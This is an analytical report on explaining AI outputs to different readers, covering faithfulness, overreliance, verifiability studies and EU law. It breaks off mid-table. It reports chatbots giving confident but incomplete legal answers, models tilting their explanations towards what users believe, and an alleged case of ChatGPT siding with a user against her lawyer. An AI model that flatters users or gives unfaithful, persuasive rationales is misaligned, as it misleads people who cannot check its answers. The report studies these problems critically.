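# Explaining AI outputs to different audiences, and the risk of convincing people who cannot check them

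## What an explanation of an AI output is and what it is for

An explanation of an AI output is anything a system shows with the output to tell the reader why it gave that output or why the reader should believe it. Researchers in explainable AI have built such explanations since the expert systems of the 1970s, largely in the hope that knowing the reasons helps readers judge the answer better. This hope is least justified when the reader does not know the subject.

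*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) put the same case to ChatGPT and to a property lawyer. A UK landlord had told a tenant at the start that their dog was fine, but was now threatening eviction under a "no pets" clause in the contract. ChatGPT answered that the spoken consent could amount to a waiver or a change of the contract if the tenant had evidence of it. It cited the Housing Act 1988 and the Consumer Rights Act 2015 and suggested getting legal advice. The lawyer's answer depended on whether the agreement also had a term requiring changes to be in writing, which ChatGPT did not mention. If it did, a Supreme Court ruling would make that term binding and seriously weaken the argument from the spoken promise.

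The tenant could look for such a term in a minute, but only after someone has mentioned it, and nothing in ChatGPT's answer indicates that anything is missing. Across 18 cases of this sort, lay participants who did not know who had written the advice were more willing to act on ChatGPT's. On a nine-point scale, they rated their willingness at 7.23 for ChatGPT's advice and 6.74 for the other advice in an experiment with 50 participants, and at 7.08 and 6.82 in a repeat with 78. The gap is modest, and the experiments did not measure whether the advice was right.

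The law has also changed since then. According to *Renting with pets*, a guide from the housing charity Shelter, private tenants in England have had a right to request a pet since 1 May 2026, and the landlord cannot unreasonably refuse. Harlow Council's *Changes to private renting law (Renters’ Rights Act)* says that an existing "no pets" term no longer applies. A chatbot that repeated the 2024 answer to an English tenant today would be stating outdated law in the same confident tone.

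Many people are in the tenant's position. *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) cites a survey by the law-firm software company Clio in which nearly one in four US adults had used AI to answer a legal question. The Open University tested chatbots on legal questions and found that the answers were well written but sometimes wrong or missing important law. It also found them very hard to judge without legal knowledge.

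### Kinds of explanation

Sentences like ChatGPT's are only one kind of explanation. Suppose a hospital system reads a chest X-ray and outputs "pneumonia". It could back that up in several ways:

- A confidence score estimates how likely the output is to be right: "87%", or in words, "fairly confident".
- A heat map is an image overlay marking the regions that most influenced the prediction, say a red patch over the lower left lung.
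- Similar past cases let the reader compare: three earlier X-rays that looked like this one, with the diagnoses that doctors later confirmed.
- A rationale is an explanation in ordinary sentences, usually written by a language model: "The cloudy area in the left lung, together with the fever, suggests an infection."
- A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a language model produces before its final answer, perhaps a page that raises heart failure, drops it and settles on pneumonia. Some products show only a summary of the trace.

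A heat map usually comes from a separate procedure that probes the model from outside or traces its calculations. A rationale is further text from a language model, often the same one that gave the answer, in which case researchers call it a self-explanation. Rationales are appealing mainly because they take almost no effort to produce and anyone can read them.

### Three things a reader may want to know

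A reader may want to know whether the output is correct, what made the system produce it, or what to do next. These questions are easy to confuse, and an explanation that answers one can be useless for the others.

An explanation can show that an AI's answer is wrong without showing why the AI gave it. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes experiments in which an AI proposed a route out of a maze. One version of the explanation showed the route in red up to the point where it hit a wall and in blue after that, so anyone could see that the route was impossible. The picture did not show why the system had proposed the route, but nobody needed to know that to solve the maze.

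The reverse happens as well. An image-recognition system from 2017 had learned to spot horses by looking for a copyright tag that happened to appear on horse pictures. A heat map glowing over the tag would tell a developer exactly what was wrong with that system. It would not tell anyone whether the picture in front of them showed a horse. (It probably did, which is how the trick came to work.)

Knowing what to do takes facts that the system may not have. Davies, who is a lawyer, imagines a business owner who asks a chatbot whether a late shipment lets her cancel a supply contract. The chatbot may point her to the right paragraph of the agreement. A lawyer would also ask what she told the supplier when she learned of the delay, which she may not have thought to mention. Hindustan Times' *People Are Using AI for Divorce Advice* reports the real case of Logan Burns, a father in a custody dispute.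 He learned from ChatGPT that a state's courts can generally rule on custody once a child has lived there for six months. His children had moved to Montana more recently, so he wrote to the judge there that the court had no jurisdiction over the case. ChatGPT's general rule was accurate, but it has an exception for emergencies, and Burns had filed an emergency request himself. He ended up apologising to the judge.

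Even the question "is it correct?" can lack a clear answer. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes the annotation instructions for a collection of German contract clauses. Whether a clause is void can depend on whether one party is a consumer, and only a court can finally decide, so the annotators labelled a clause "potentially void" if they thought a consumer could successfully challenge it. An outsider's checks are also less thorough than they feel. Davies warns that a reader can find a case cited by a chatbot on a court's website and feel reassured, without noticing that the judge held something else.

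### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. It is plausible if it seems right to its reader, even if it is unfaithful or the output is wrong. The two terms sound similar, so people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

The horse system shows the difference between a faithful explanation and a plausible one. The heat map over the copyright tag is faithful, but most people would find the tag an absurd reason for answering "horse". Suppose someone attached a language model to the system, and it explained the same output by saying that the animal has a mane, hooves and a long muzzle. That would be plausible, but false as an account of how the system reached its answer. The answer is right in both cases, but a faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong one. If the same tag were put on a photograph of a tractor,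 the system might well answer "horse" again, and the heat map over the tag would be just as faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) makes the general point that a model can be wrong and explain its error faithfully, or give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its prediction.

Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has the true explanation to compare with, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out. Researchers instead use indirect checks, such as removing the words that an explanation identifies as decisive and seeing whether the output changes.

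Plausibility is easy to measure by asking people, but the result depends on whom one asks. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which a reader without medical training may find convincing where a doctor spots the flawed reasoning or invented content. The doctor has domain expertise, which is knowledge of the subject the output is about. AI expertise is knowledge of how such systems work and go wrong. A machine-learning engineer who rents a flat has good reason to be suspicious in general, because she knows that a language model can write a smooth justification for a false claim. That knowledge does not help her notice that the answer about her dog omitted the question of changes in writing. The property lawyer would notice at once, even if he had no idea how a language model works. The difference between these kinds of expertise is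 one reason why a doctor, a patient and a developer need different explanations of the same output, and studies that sort people simply into "experts" and "novices" can blur it.

### Accepting and rejecting outputs

However an explanation affects a reader's understanding, the reader will either accept or reject the output, and the output is either right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

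| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| Output is wrong | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the same two definitions and reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. That condition excludes a reader who accepts everything from a system that is right nine times in ten. Such a reader does well on average and never underrelies, but accepts all of the system's errors. An explanation that only makes people more willing to accept outputs reduces underreliance but increases overreliance, so a fair test has to measure how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones separately from how readily they accept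 them.

Some researchers define overreliance and underreliance more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance as switching from a right answer after receiving wrong advice. It defines underreliance, which it calls incorrect self-reliance, as keeping a wrong answer after receiving right advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, counts errors in much the same way. Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from the AI, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The rate at which the AI misled them rose above 10% when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

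Those numbers are small and may not apply to the tenant. The narrow definition needs a first answer to compare with, which the tenant doesn't have. That definition also leaves out anyone whose own wrong guess matches the AI's wrong answer, since that person never switches. This report uses the broad definitions from here on because they cover both cases.

A lawsuit shows what overreliance could look like at its worst, if the plaintiff's account is true. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) summarises the complaint that the insurer Nippon Life filed against OpenAI in March 2026. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim, and her lawyer told her that the release she had signed was final. She allegedly uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. According to the complaint, ChatGPT said he was, and she then fired her lawyers and tried to reopen the case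 herself, with 21 motions that ChatGPT helped to write. These remain allegations, as the case was still pending in October, when Kalish (2026) wrote about it in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. Dela Torre already had a professional's advice when she asked ChatGPT, but she could check neither answer and, according to Nippon, went with the one that agreed with her.

Whether it is worse to accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one depends on what the reader can fall back on. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that designers should guard against overreliance first. An ASHA, a community health worker in India, still has her training, supervisors and peers if she rejects a correct answer, but she may give the wrong dose if she acts on a wrong one. This argument is persuasive where the fallback is good. But *Monitoring Human Dependence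 On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) describes a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, leading to deaths the diagnosis could have prevented. Similarly, a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer and dismisses a correct answer about keeping a dog may give the dog up.

### From too little explanation to too much

The earlier worry was that AI systems gave no explanation for their outputs. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. The neural networks that came later had no such rules to list. A classifier, a system that sorts inputs into categories, would output only a label such as "pneumonia" or "high credit risk", and by the 2010s people were asking on what grounds such systems scored defendants and borrowers. Researchers responded with methods that explain a model's outputs without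 examining its internals. LIME, one of the best known, fits a simple model to the complicated one's behaviour around a single case and uses it to show which parts of the input mattered there.

Language models will give a reason for any answer, including a wrong one. Herrewijnen and colleagues give several grounds for doubting that such reasons are faithful. The model has no access to the process that generated its answer, and the same process generates the explanation. Asking for an explanation can itself change the answer. Models also tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which biases the stated reason towards what that person already believes. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested several kinds of self-explanation for consistency and found that faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation.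 They concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

Newer evidence is more favourable to self-explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that seeing a model's self-explanation helps other models predict what it will do on related inputs. Predictions improved for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Reasoning traces also helped. So these texts carry information about what drives a model. However, the readers in that test were language models, and their task was to predict behaviour, whether or not it was correct. Given ChatGPT's rationale about the dog, such a model might predict quite well what ChatGPT would answer about a cat, but that would not tell the tenant whether the landlord can evict.

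## Why the same output needs different explanations for different readers

The tenant with the dog and a researcher trying to predict ChatGPT's next answer have different questions about the same rationale, and an explanation is good or bad only as an answer to a particular question.

### Explanations as answers to questions

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen argues that a why-question has three parts. The topic is the fact to explain, the contrast class is the set of alternatives the asker has in mind, and the relevance relation determines what kind of thing counts as a reason, such as a physical cause or somebody's purpose. Suppose a model labels a photographed mole "melanoma", a dangerous skin cancer, and someone asks why. They may mean why melanoma rather than a harmless mole, or why this mole rather than the one beside it. "Its border is irregular"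 answers the first question, but not the second if the neighbouring mole has an equally irregular border.

Van Fraassen also judged answers against what the people in the conversation already accept. Given that background, a good answer must be credible and must favour the fact being explained over its alternatives. So a sentence that explains a good deal to a dermatologist may explain nothing to her patient.

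In a well-known 1987 objection, Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued that van Fraassen's account sets no limit on what counts as relevant, so an astrologer's answer would explain a death to anyone who thinks the stars are relevant. A plausible but unfaithful AI rationale can suit its reader in the same way. The reader's situation determines which question an explanation should answer, but not whether the answer is true.

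Psychologists have found that people ask for and give explanations roughly as van Fraassen described. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 social science publications for AI researchers. People usually want to know why an event happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil, and they settle for one or two causes that made the difference rather than the complete cause. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door shut, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain that too.

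Foils also make explaining easier. The eight legs are enough to explain why a program classed an image as a spider and not a beetle, since a beetle has six. But people usually leave the foil unspoken, so the designer has to guess it. Some philosophers Miller cites doubt that there always is one. Van Bouwel and Weber think that people who are merely curious often want the full causal explanation, and that people have a foil in mind when something unexpected happens. An alarming result about a mole would usually count as unexpected.

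Miller also found that citing a probability is a worse explanation than citing a cause. A reader who sees "83%" has some idea how far to believe the label, but doesn't know why the model chose it.

### Three ways of sorting readers

*A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that the topic and the reader together determine what an explanation has to achieve. Designers cannot interview every reader, so researchers have tried to sort readers into groups with predictable needs.

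Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, sort people by their role around a system:

- Creators build the system.
- Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs.
- Executors make decisions informed by those outputs.
- Decision-subjects are the people whom the decisions affect.
- Data-subjects are the people whose personal data trained the system.
- Examiners audit or investigate it.

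At a lender, the employee who deals with customers is an operator, the senior staff who set the rules are executors, and the loan applicant is a decision-subject. Separating these roles helps expose conflicts between them. The applicant wants to know how to get a better risk score, but the lender worries that an applicant who knows will game the system.

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) uses five classes of people: users, developers, affected parties, regulators, and deployers, who put the system into service. It focuses mainly on what each class wants. It lists 29 wants, drawn from more than 100 papers, and matches each to the classes most likely to have it. For example, developers want to find bugs, and affected parties want fairness. In the paper's model, an explanation gives people information that changes their understanding,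 and only through that change can it satisfy what they want. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) still draws on the five classes in work on the EU's AI Act.

The list of wants calls for some caution because, as Langer and colleagues point out, most of the papers behind it only claim that explanations help, and few tested it. The list also gives "verification", the ability to evaluate whether a system does what it is supposed to do, as a want of developers, and "confidence" as a want of users. This is odd, because a doctor or a tenant needs to check an output at least as much as a developer does. Langer and colleagues made some of these matches by common sense where the papers named no class.

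*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) separates what people know from what they need. Knowledge can be formal (textbook theory), instrumental (skill in applying the theory and using tools) or personal (lived experience). Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. Needs have three levels. The top level is the long-term goals of understanding and trusting a model, the middle level is seven objectives, such as improving the model, deciding what to do with an output or contesting a decision, and the bottom level is concrete tasks, such as judging whether a single prediction is reliable. One task can serve several objectives. For example, a doctor choosing a treatment and a lawyer contesting a decision may both need to judge whether a single prediction is reliable.

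They argue against sorting by role because it puts people with very different knowledge in the same group. A doctor and a patient are both "consumers" of a diagnostic model. Both also use it to make decisions, the doctor about what treatment to offer and the patient about whether to have it. Tomsett and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied their own six roles to medicine, and called it debatable whether the executor was the doctor or the patient. One person can also have two roles, like a dermatologist who finds a mole on her own arm.

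Ranking readers on a single scale from novice to expert doesn't work much better. Suresh and colleagues note that doctors who know little about machine learning still bring useful habits from other clinical technology, such as not expecting every output to be right. A patient who knows no medicine may be the only person who knows how long the mole has been there.

A reader's role is still a decent guide to what they want to know. A patient may be deciding whether to have a biopsy, while a regulator probably isn't. But role is a poor guide to which answers a reader can understand, and a worse one to which answers they can check.

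### One mole, five readers

Suppose a family doctor photographs a mole and a model returns "melanoma, 83%". The developer set the percentages using photographs from specialist skin clinics. It knows that the model does badly on dark skin and on freshly scratched moles. It does not know that many of the melanoma photographs used in training had a ruler in them, and that the model has partly learned to recognise rulers. (The case and all its figures are invented.)

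The family doctor has to choose between referring the patient and monitoring the mole. She needs to know that a score of 83% does not mean an 83% chance of melanoma in her own practice. Suppose one in five moles photographed in the skin clinics is a melanoma, which is odds of 1 to 4. A score of 83% there corresponds to odds of about 5 to 1, so the photograph has raised the odds roughly twentyfold. In family practice, perhaps one photographed mole in a hundred is a melanoma, which is odds of 1 to 99. Raising those odds twentyfold gives about 1 to 5, or a one in six chance, provided that melanomas and harmless moles look much the same in both places. That is still ample reason to refer, but what she should tell the patient is very different. If her explanation states where the percentages come from, she can avoid mistaking the clinics' figure for her own.

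The patient mostly wants to know what happens next. She could use something like this:

> The computer check found signs of melanoma, a serious skin cancer. About one in six people who get this result at a family doctor's have it. The check is less reliable on dark skin and on moles that have recently been scratched. A specialist should examine the mole soon and may remove it for testing.

She cannot tell whether the model misjudged the mole's border, but she can notice that the photograph shows somebody else's shoulder, or remember that she caught the mole with a fingernail on Tuesday. Suresh and colleagues call this personal knowledge, and nobody else in the chain has it.

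Some harmless warty growths closely resemble melanoma, so the dermatologist wants to know why the system chose one diagnosis over the other. A heat map helps her only partly. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, give the example of a map that highlights a young person's teeth as the reason for the label "young adult". The map does not show whether the white colour or the smile mattered. Similarly, a red patch on the edge of the mole could refer to its colour or its shape. She would do better with the map plus a named feature and a few similar moles with confirmed diagnoses. She could then catch a misread feature, such as an "irregular border" that is actually a fold of skin.

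The developer wants to know why the mole scored 83% in one photograph and 40% in another. He needs heat maps from hundreds of cases and access to the training pictures. With those, he could find that the model responds to the ruler, crop it out and see the scores fall. The dermatologist might also notice the ruler if her heat map highlighted it, and she needs no AI expertise to know that a ruler shouldn't affect the score. But she would have seen the problem in one photograph, and only the developer can find out how many others it affects.

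The regulator has to decide whether family doctors should use the model, or only skin clinics. An explanation of one result does little to help with that decision. The regulator needs error rates broken down by skin colour, camera and place of use, which can reveal failures that no single case would, such as a high rate of missed melanomas on dark skin. If a patient later complains, the regulator will also need the explanation the doctor saw at the time. Tomsett and colleagues therefore argue that any explanation generated afterwards for an examiner should be identical to the original.

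Writing five versions is therefore useful in practice, because it puts the same output in front of people who would notice different mistakes. For example, the regulator will never hear about the fingernail, and the patient can't discover the problem with the rulers.

### What must stay the same in every version

Different readers' checks can be combined only if the readers are all checking the same thing, so every version of the explanation needs to give the same claim, the same uncertainty and the same known conditions of failure.

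The claim is that the photograph shows signs of melanoma and a specialist should look at the mole. If the regulator's file describes the model as an aid for deciding whom to refer, but the patient reads on her sheet that she has cancer, the regulator has approved something other than what the patient received.

Each version can word the uncertainty differently, as long as the amount stays the same. "One in six" and "odds of 1 to 5" are equivalent, but a patient may find one easier to understand. Copying "83%" into every version would make them consistent only in appearance, because the figure comes from the clinics, and the doctor and patient would take it as the chance for this mole.

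Readers with the least expertise have the most need to know when an output would be wrong, because they can often tell whether a stated condition applies to them even if they cannot follow the reasoning. The tenant with the dog would have gone back to the contract if the explanation had mentioned changes in writing.

Everything else can change with the reader, including the form. In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) explained an Austrian algorithm for scoring job-seekers' employment chances to 30 people. Each person got the same added information through a text, a conversation or an interactive display. A hospital could likewise offer the information in its mole sheets in different forms.

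Some published advice goes against this rule. In *A Survey of Explainable AI*, Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023) discuss how to explain a cancer detector for X-rays to much the same readers. The engineer gets heat maps, and the oncologist gets the visible signs of a tumour. They say the patient must feel confident in the diagnosis but needs neither the science nor the model's workings. They suggest showing her X-rays that the model and human experts labelled alike, to convince her that the model is at least as good as a doctor. Although every one of those X-rays could be genuine, a set picked for agreement omits the cases in which the model and the doctors disagreed, and it would look just as convincing beside a wrong diagnosis.

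Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if it gets someone to act in a positive way. For example, it might persuade a frightened patient to stop putting off a visit to the clinic. But this argument only works if the model's output is right. If the model labelled a real melanoma "harmless", equally skilful persuasion would keep her at home.

### Every simplification omits something

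One could object that the rule is impossible to follow, because every explanation leaves things out. On Miller's account, that selection is a normal part of explaining, and simplified models such as LIME's do it too. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) says that a simplified model should both fit the original and be easy for its intended users to understand, but it is often hard to have both. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) describe the same conflict between readers, where the detail that developers find useful may overwhelm end users, while a simplified version may fall short of what regulators need.

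The reasons given can vary with the reader. The patient's sheet can leave out the heat map, the border and the training data, but it should not leave out a known fact that would change what she does or how far she believes the result. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells a rejected applicant she would have got the loan if she had a higher income, had spent ten more years in her job and had asked for $100,000 less. This is accurate, but the bank deliberately withholds the fact that she would also have got the loan if she were a man. If she knew that, she might well go to a lawyer instead of looking for a better-paid job. Simplicity doesn't justify the omission either, because the reason the bank withheld is shorter than the one it gave.

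This test is hard to apply because a designer has to work out which facts would matter to readers they have never met, and those readers will probably not read a sheet that lists every conceivable warning. The job is manageable for a model that only classifies moles, but nobody can list in advance the conditions under which a chatbot that takes questions on tenancies, custody and disability insurance will fail. If the chatbot also writes a new rationale for each reader, there is no fixed core to compare the versions with. No version can include a warning about a fault like the ruler until someone has found it.

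### What EU law requires for each reader

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, people subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about how much explanation this required. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. It could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

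In the terms used here, the Court asked for an explanation that is faithful, suited to a lay reader and built around a foil. On the lender's concern about revealing too much, the Court said that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, and they differ by reader:

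| Article | Reader | What the reader should get |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The organisation that uses the system | Enough transparency to interpret outputs, and instructions covering accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks |
| 14 | The person who oversees the system | The means to understand its limits, interpret its outputs, stay alert to automation bias (relying too readily on a machine) and override or stop it |
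| 86 | A person significantly and adversely affected by a decision | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Most of these requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month. Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The timing for Article 86 is less clear. It is outside the chapter that contains those duties but covers only systems on the high-risk list, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

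Even then, these rules would not clearly cover the patient with the mole. Her right under Article 15(1)(h) is secure only for decisions made solely by automated means, and her doctor decides on the referral. (The Court held in *SCHUFA* in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so the answer might change if her doctor always followed the model.) Article 86 covers the listed areas, but a diagnostic model normally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it falls in one of those areas. She would therefore have to rely on her doctor's ordinary duty to inform patients. Articles 13 and 14 should ensure that the clinic and the doctor receive the warning about scratched moles, but neither article requires them to pass it on to the patient, who may be the only one who knows about the fingernail.

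## Why an explanation can convince a reader who cannot check it

The patient with the mole will probably get some explanation of her result, whatever the law requires, and she may well find it convincing. The more easily an explanation of a wrong result would have convinced her, the less this one should raise her confidence.

### How far an explanation should move belief

Suppose a system answers 70% of questions correctly and attaches an explanation to every answer. A reader finds the explanation convincing with probability *a* if the answer is right and *b* if it is wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence, a reader who is convinced should multiply the odds that the answer is right by the likelihood ratio, *a*/*b*.

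Take a reader who can check a fair amount, so that *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3. The odds start at 7 to 3. Multiplying them by 3 gives 7 to 1, so her belief should rise from 0.70 to 0.875. For a reader who cannot check, *a* and *b* are equal. The ratio is 1, and her belief should stay at 0.70. Counting 100 answers gives the same result:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
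| Reader who can check: convincing | 63 | 9 | 87.5% |
| Reader who can check: unconvincing | 7 | 21 | 25% |
| Reader who cannot check: convincing | 63 | 27 | 70% |
| Reader who cannot check: unconvincing | 7 | 3 | 70% |

A reader is uncritically reassured when she updates as if right answers were three times as likely as wrong ones to come with an explanation that convinces her (*a*/*b* = 3), although the two are equally likely to (*a*/*b* = 1). She then expects one in eight of the answers that convinced her to be wrong, but three in ten are. This can happen even if she rejects half of all explanations for being vague or badly written, as long as such explanations are no more common with wrong answers than with right ones.

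The ratio depends on the reader as well as the explanation. ChatGPT's rationale about the dog might convince nearly every tenant whether or not the contract required changes in writing, while a property lawyer would notice the gap. Readers who "cannot check" an explanation can usually still catch some errors. The patient can recognize that a photograph shows somebody else's shoulder, so the ratio for that error is high, but it is about 1 for a misjudged border.

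The ratio can also fall below 1. If a system wrote more elaborate explanations for its wrong answers, and a reader liked elaborate explanations, then finding one convincing should make her *less* confident. (Training a model on human approval could push in this direction, since it rewards convincing text whether or not the text is right.)

Explanations should make a reader more confident about some answers and less confident about others. In the table, the reader who can check ends up with a confidence of 0.875 in 72 answers and 0.25 in the other 28, which averages 0.70, the confidence she started with. If a reader starts with an accurate idea of the system's reliability and the explanations make her more confident about nearly every answer, much of the increase is unjustified.

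### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve people's decisions only as far as they help people verify whether the AI's answer is correct. The paper compares the useful cases to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions can take impossibly long to find but are quick to check. A large maze is similar, because following a route the AI has drawn is much easier than finding one.

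Checking of this kind helps even when the AI is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine a person who gets 80% of cases right alone, working with an AI that gets 10% right. If she can always recognise the AI's right answers, she can accept those, solve the rest herself and get 82% right. A reader who accepts every answer from a much better AI, one that is right 70% of the time, gets 70% right.

Explanations that take the same form can differ in whether they let the reader check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld compare two that both highlight text. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI answers "Ulm", a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia saying he was born there is conclusive. If the AI labels a film review "positive" and highlights the phrases praising the special effects and the theme, the reader learns what the AI responded to. But the review goes on to call the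 film terrible, which the reader will discover only by reading the whole thing.

On this account, it matters little for a single decision whether an explanation is faithful to how the AI reached its answer. A route through a maze, for example, is equally easy to check however the AI found it. A faithful explanation can sometimes reveal an error, such as when it highlights something outside the lung in a scan for lung cancer. Fok and Weld think this is rare, because an AI can also reach a wrong answer for a credible reason or a right answer for a bad one.

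The account applies only if the reader knows enough about the task to recognise a solution. Everyone knows that a path cannot go through a wall, but the tenant saw nothing obviously wrong in ChatGPT's answer about the dog. Some answers, such as a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, cannot be verified by anyone at the time.

Fok and Weld support their account with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations allowed checking in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better when people saw just the AI's answers and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as checkable, after the results had been published. The table therefore shows that their account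 fits past experiments, which is easier than predicting new ones.

### Hard mazes and hard biographies

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested a closely related idea in the maze experiments mentioned earlier, with 731 online participants. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, and accept the answer unchecked when the effort isn't worth it. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier.

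Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. In the first study, with 340 people, half saw only the suggestion and half also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route ran through a wall. The highlighted route reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no detectable difference in small (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25) ones.

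The later studies changed one part of the calculation at a time:

- Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 170 more people the same routes in words ("left, up, right..."). People overrelied more than with the highlighted route, and about as much as with no explanation at all.
- They made errors more obvious for another 31 people, by ending the route at the wall or turning it blue beyond it. None of the 15 people who saw the blue version accepted a wrong answer.
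- They paid 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze. Overreliance was lower at 50 cents.
- They asked 76 people how much pay they would give up to get an explanation. People gave up more for medium mazes than for small ones, and more for highlighted routes than for written ones.

These results are good evidence that overreliance is partly a matter of effort. The comparison between written and highlighted routes is especially useful because both contained exactly the same information. But the theory is somewhat hard to disprove. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a benefit for medium mazes too, and when they found none, they suggested that those mazes weren't hard enough. They also report starting two earlier studies with questions about Wikipedia articles, which they stopped early after seeing no large effect. They again concluded that the hard version had been too easy,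 since people could skim five paragraphs for a keyword.

The mazes also leave out the main difficulty for a lay reader like the tenant, which is not knowing what to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes because they need no domain knowledge, and made sure that every wrong answer had a visible flaw. The experiments therefore show what happens when people can check an answer but might not bother.

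Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied a situation closer to hers in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. All the biographies took about the same effort to read, but some could fit several of these professions. The researchers measured this ambiguity by how much people disagreed when answering without help. A simple AI then suggested a profession, and for about half the participants it also highlighted the words that had counted most for and against its answer.

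The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. On the easy ones, people who saw highlights agreed with the AI's wrong answer less often than people who saw only the answer. This difference shrank as the biographies became more ambiguous, and on the hardest ones, people who saw highlights agreed slightly more often.

This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The change with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with the AI (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118). Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the AI raised agreement with the wrong answer compared with people working alone, and found no significant difference between the two groups at any level of difficulty. The study also covered only one task and one kind of highlight.

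Explanations helped on hard mazes in one experiment and on easy biographies in the other, but these results need not conflict, because "hard" means different things in the two experiments. A large maze takes a lot of work to solve, but it has one clear solution that anyone can recognise. An ambiguous biography can be read in a minute, but the reader is still unsure at the end, so she has nothing to compare the highlighted words with. In the model, a route through a wall brings *b* down towards zero, while a highlighted word in an ambiguous biography leaves *b* close to *a*.

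Legal and medical questions are often both laborious and uncertain. An explanation can remove the labour, for example by quoting the clause that an answer depends on so that the tenant only has to check it against her contract, but it can't easily settle whether some other clause matters more. Zhang and colleagues suggest using labour-saving explanations where people already find each decision easy but have thousands to make, as in moderating online content.

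### Why empty reasons can persuade

An explanation may make readers who cannot check it more confident even when it doesn't help them, which would leave them worse off than if they had no explanation. Much of the psychology behind this worry predates modern AI, and some of it is less well supported than its reputation suggests.

In the most famous study, *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter approached 120 people at a photocopier in a New York university library and asked to use it first. Some people heard no reason, some heard a real one ("because I'm in a rush"), and some heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if not.

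| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
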